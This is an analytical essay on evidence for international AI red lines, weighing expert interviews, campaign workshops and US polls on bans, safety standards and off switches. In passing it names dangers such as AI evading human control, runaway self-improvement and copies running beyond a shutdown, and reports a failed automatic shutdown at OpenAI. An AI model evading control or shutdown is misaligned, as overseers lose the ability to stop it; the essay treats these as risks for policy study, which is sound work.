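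Another weakness of the counts is that they depend on Claude, which Field and colleagues used to sort the interviewees' positions into categories. Claude read each transcript separately and could answer "unsure". Field alone identified the broader themes, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have reached the same results. Only 19 people were classified on red lines, so two or three mistakes could change the balance, and the interviewees' reasons are more useful than the totals.

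### The campaign's workshops

According to the organisers, the Global Call's workshops produced much more agreement, and the same six dangers came up every time. The 76 participants in the Athens Roundtable session came from 16 countries and included people from governments, AI companies and national AI safety institutes.

The organisers selected these participants and encouraged them to name risks that should never be permitted. Someone who thought red lines were a bad idea would have had trouble answering. The Future Society then used a software platform to analyse the transcripts. It presents the resulting red lines as ideas with notable support, but does not claim full consensus.

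The number six also depends on who groups the dangers. The Athens report has seven categories of danger in its main text and eight in its annex, which lists children's safety separately. Both lists include AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice, neither of which is among the campaign's six. All six match examples on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website. But the organisers have updated that page since the launch, so the workshops may have influenced the examples as well as the other way round.

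The selection of participants probably explains most of the agreement that red lines are needed. It explains less of the agreement about which dangers to include, since the organisers did not dictate the answers. But specialists who read the same research and attend the same conferences could easily produce similar lists. A better test would include opponents of red lines and have outsiders sort the answers.

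The participants' doubts are more informative than their agreement, because the organisers had little reason to exaggerate those doubts. Less than three months after the campaign asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, the Athens participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was not the most practical approach. They preferred to build red lines gradually into existing laws, government purchasing and international coalitions. Many warned that red lines would be symbolic without technical verification. There was also strong support for compulsory independent testing before release, a position close to that of Field's interviewees.

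The experts disagreed more about the details. Some wanted strict bans to protect children, while others feared that broad restrictions would violate children's freedom of expression or stop them from learning to live with AI. One proposed line would ban "online learning", in which a system keeps updating itself while in use. It was aimed at runaway self-improvement, but it would also ban some ordinary recommendation systems that learn this way.

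### What the public supports

University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society. This is weak evidence of support for red lines, because a person can consider AI that risky and still oppose every proposed ban.

In a Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is stronger evidence of support for regulation than many polls provide because respondents had to consider a downside, but the question didn't specify the rules.

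A University of Maryland survey included a question about a specific red line, an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities in both parties favoured the treaty, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They also supported five proposals for domestic AI regulation, although they were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. The survey sampled 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, according to its questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents came from panels of people who had volunteered to take online surveys, and the response rate was 7.9 percent. Weighting can correct for differences in age or party between such a sample and the public, but it can't easily correct for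 an unusual interest in politics or technology.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults about a broader prohibition between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks and many researchers' view that such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Of the respondents, 30 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 percent would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

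The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey and campaigns against superintelligence, published the results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The brackets around "or Prohibition" are fair, because most respondents wanted a condition or a ban, but fewer than a third wanted a permanent ban.

Some answers in the survey also contradict each other. Among people who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support of any approach, so some of them must have supported both. When a poll asks about each policy separately, people can approve of several that no government could carry out together.

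### How the alternative changes the answer

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) avoids part of this problem by making people choose. It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, also from volunteer online panels, and offered them pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
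| A ban on AI more powerful than today's or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters chose a ban, and an opponent that only 21 percent did. Support for a ban also shifted, though less, in a parallel question about local data centres that worded the ban identically each time. It was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

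These results are consistent with support for red lines, because the mandatory standards included guardrails to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and to prevent AI from evading human control, two of the main dangers that red lines address. Voters may have preferred a few narrow limits to a halt on all progress. In a separate question, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. That question offered no competing policy, so fewer voters would probably choose such a line over a milder rule.

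Support was also lower for the international part of the campaigners' plan. Fifty-five percent backed coordinating with allies on AI standards, and 26 percent opposed it.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that development will be safe. If governments adopted this proposal, public opinion would help decide when the ban ended. The wording of polls could then matter a great deal, and the ban's supporters and opponents would have good reason to fight over it.

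### Public consent and working safeguards

A US government could reasonably claim public consent for banning smarter-than-human AI until developers could control it, since 84 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported that condition. But an international red line would also bind people in countries that none of these polls covered. People who approve of a red line also may not punish a government that breaks it, and the experiments on leaders who back down suggest that the penalty for abandoning a promise of restraint may be small.

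In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who worked in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development. However, among respondents who did best on a test of what current AI systems can do, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those who did worst. A government seeking experts to help draft a red line would therefore find many informed people willing to support one, but might meet more opposition from those whose work it would restrict.

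Polls and interviews can't establish whether a red line would work. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but the question didn't define the switch. It could mean cutting off access to chips, withdrawing a model from its users or disconnecting a data centre's power, and none of these would necessarily stop a copy running elsewhere. OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown in September 2026, but it failed when the company needed it.
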